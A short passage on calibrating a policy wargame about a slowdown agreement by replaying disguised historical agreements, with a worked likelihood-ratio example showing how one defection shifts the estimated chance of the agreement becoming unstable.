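The organisers of the slowdown game could take 15 agreements that collapsed and 15 that lasted, disguise them as Green disguised his disputes, and have similar players play all 30 under similar rules. Suppose somebody defected in 12 of the games about collapsed agreements and in six of the games about lasting ones. The likelihood ratio of a defection would be 2. If we started from even odds, a defection in the slowdown game would then raise the chance of instability to 67%, and a game without one would lower it to 25%.

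With only 30 games, the estimate would be rough. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1, where a defection wouldn't change our estimate, to about 4, where it would raise the chance of instability to 80%. Players might also treat an old agreement about warships differently from a new one about AI. But the organisers would have some evidence of whether their players were closer to the eager or the reluctant kind, which they can't get from the slowdown game alone.
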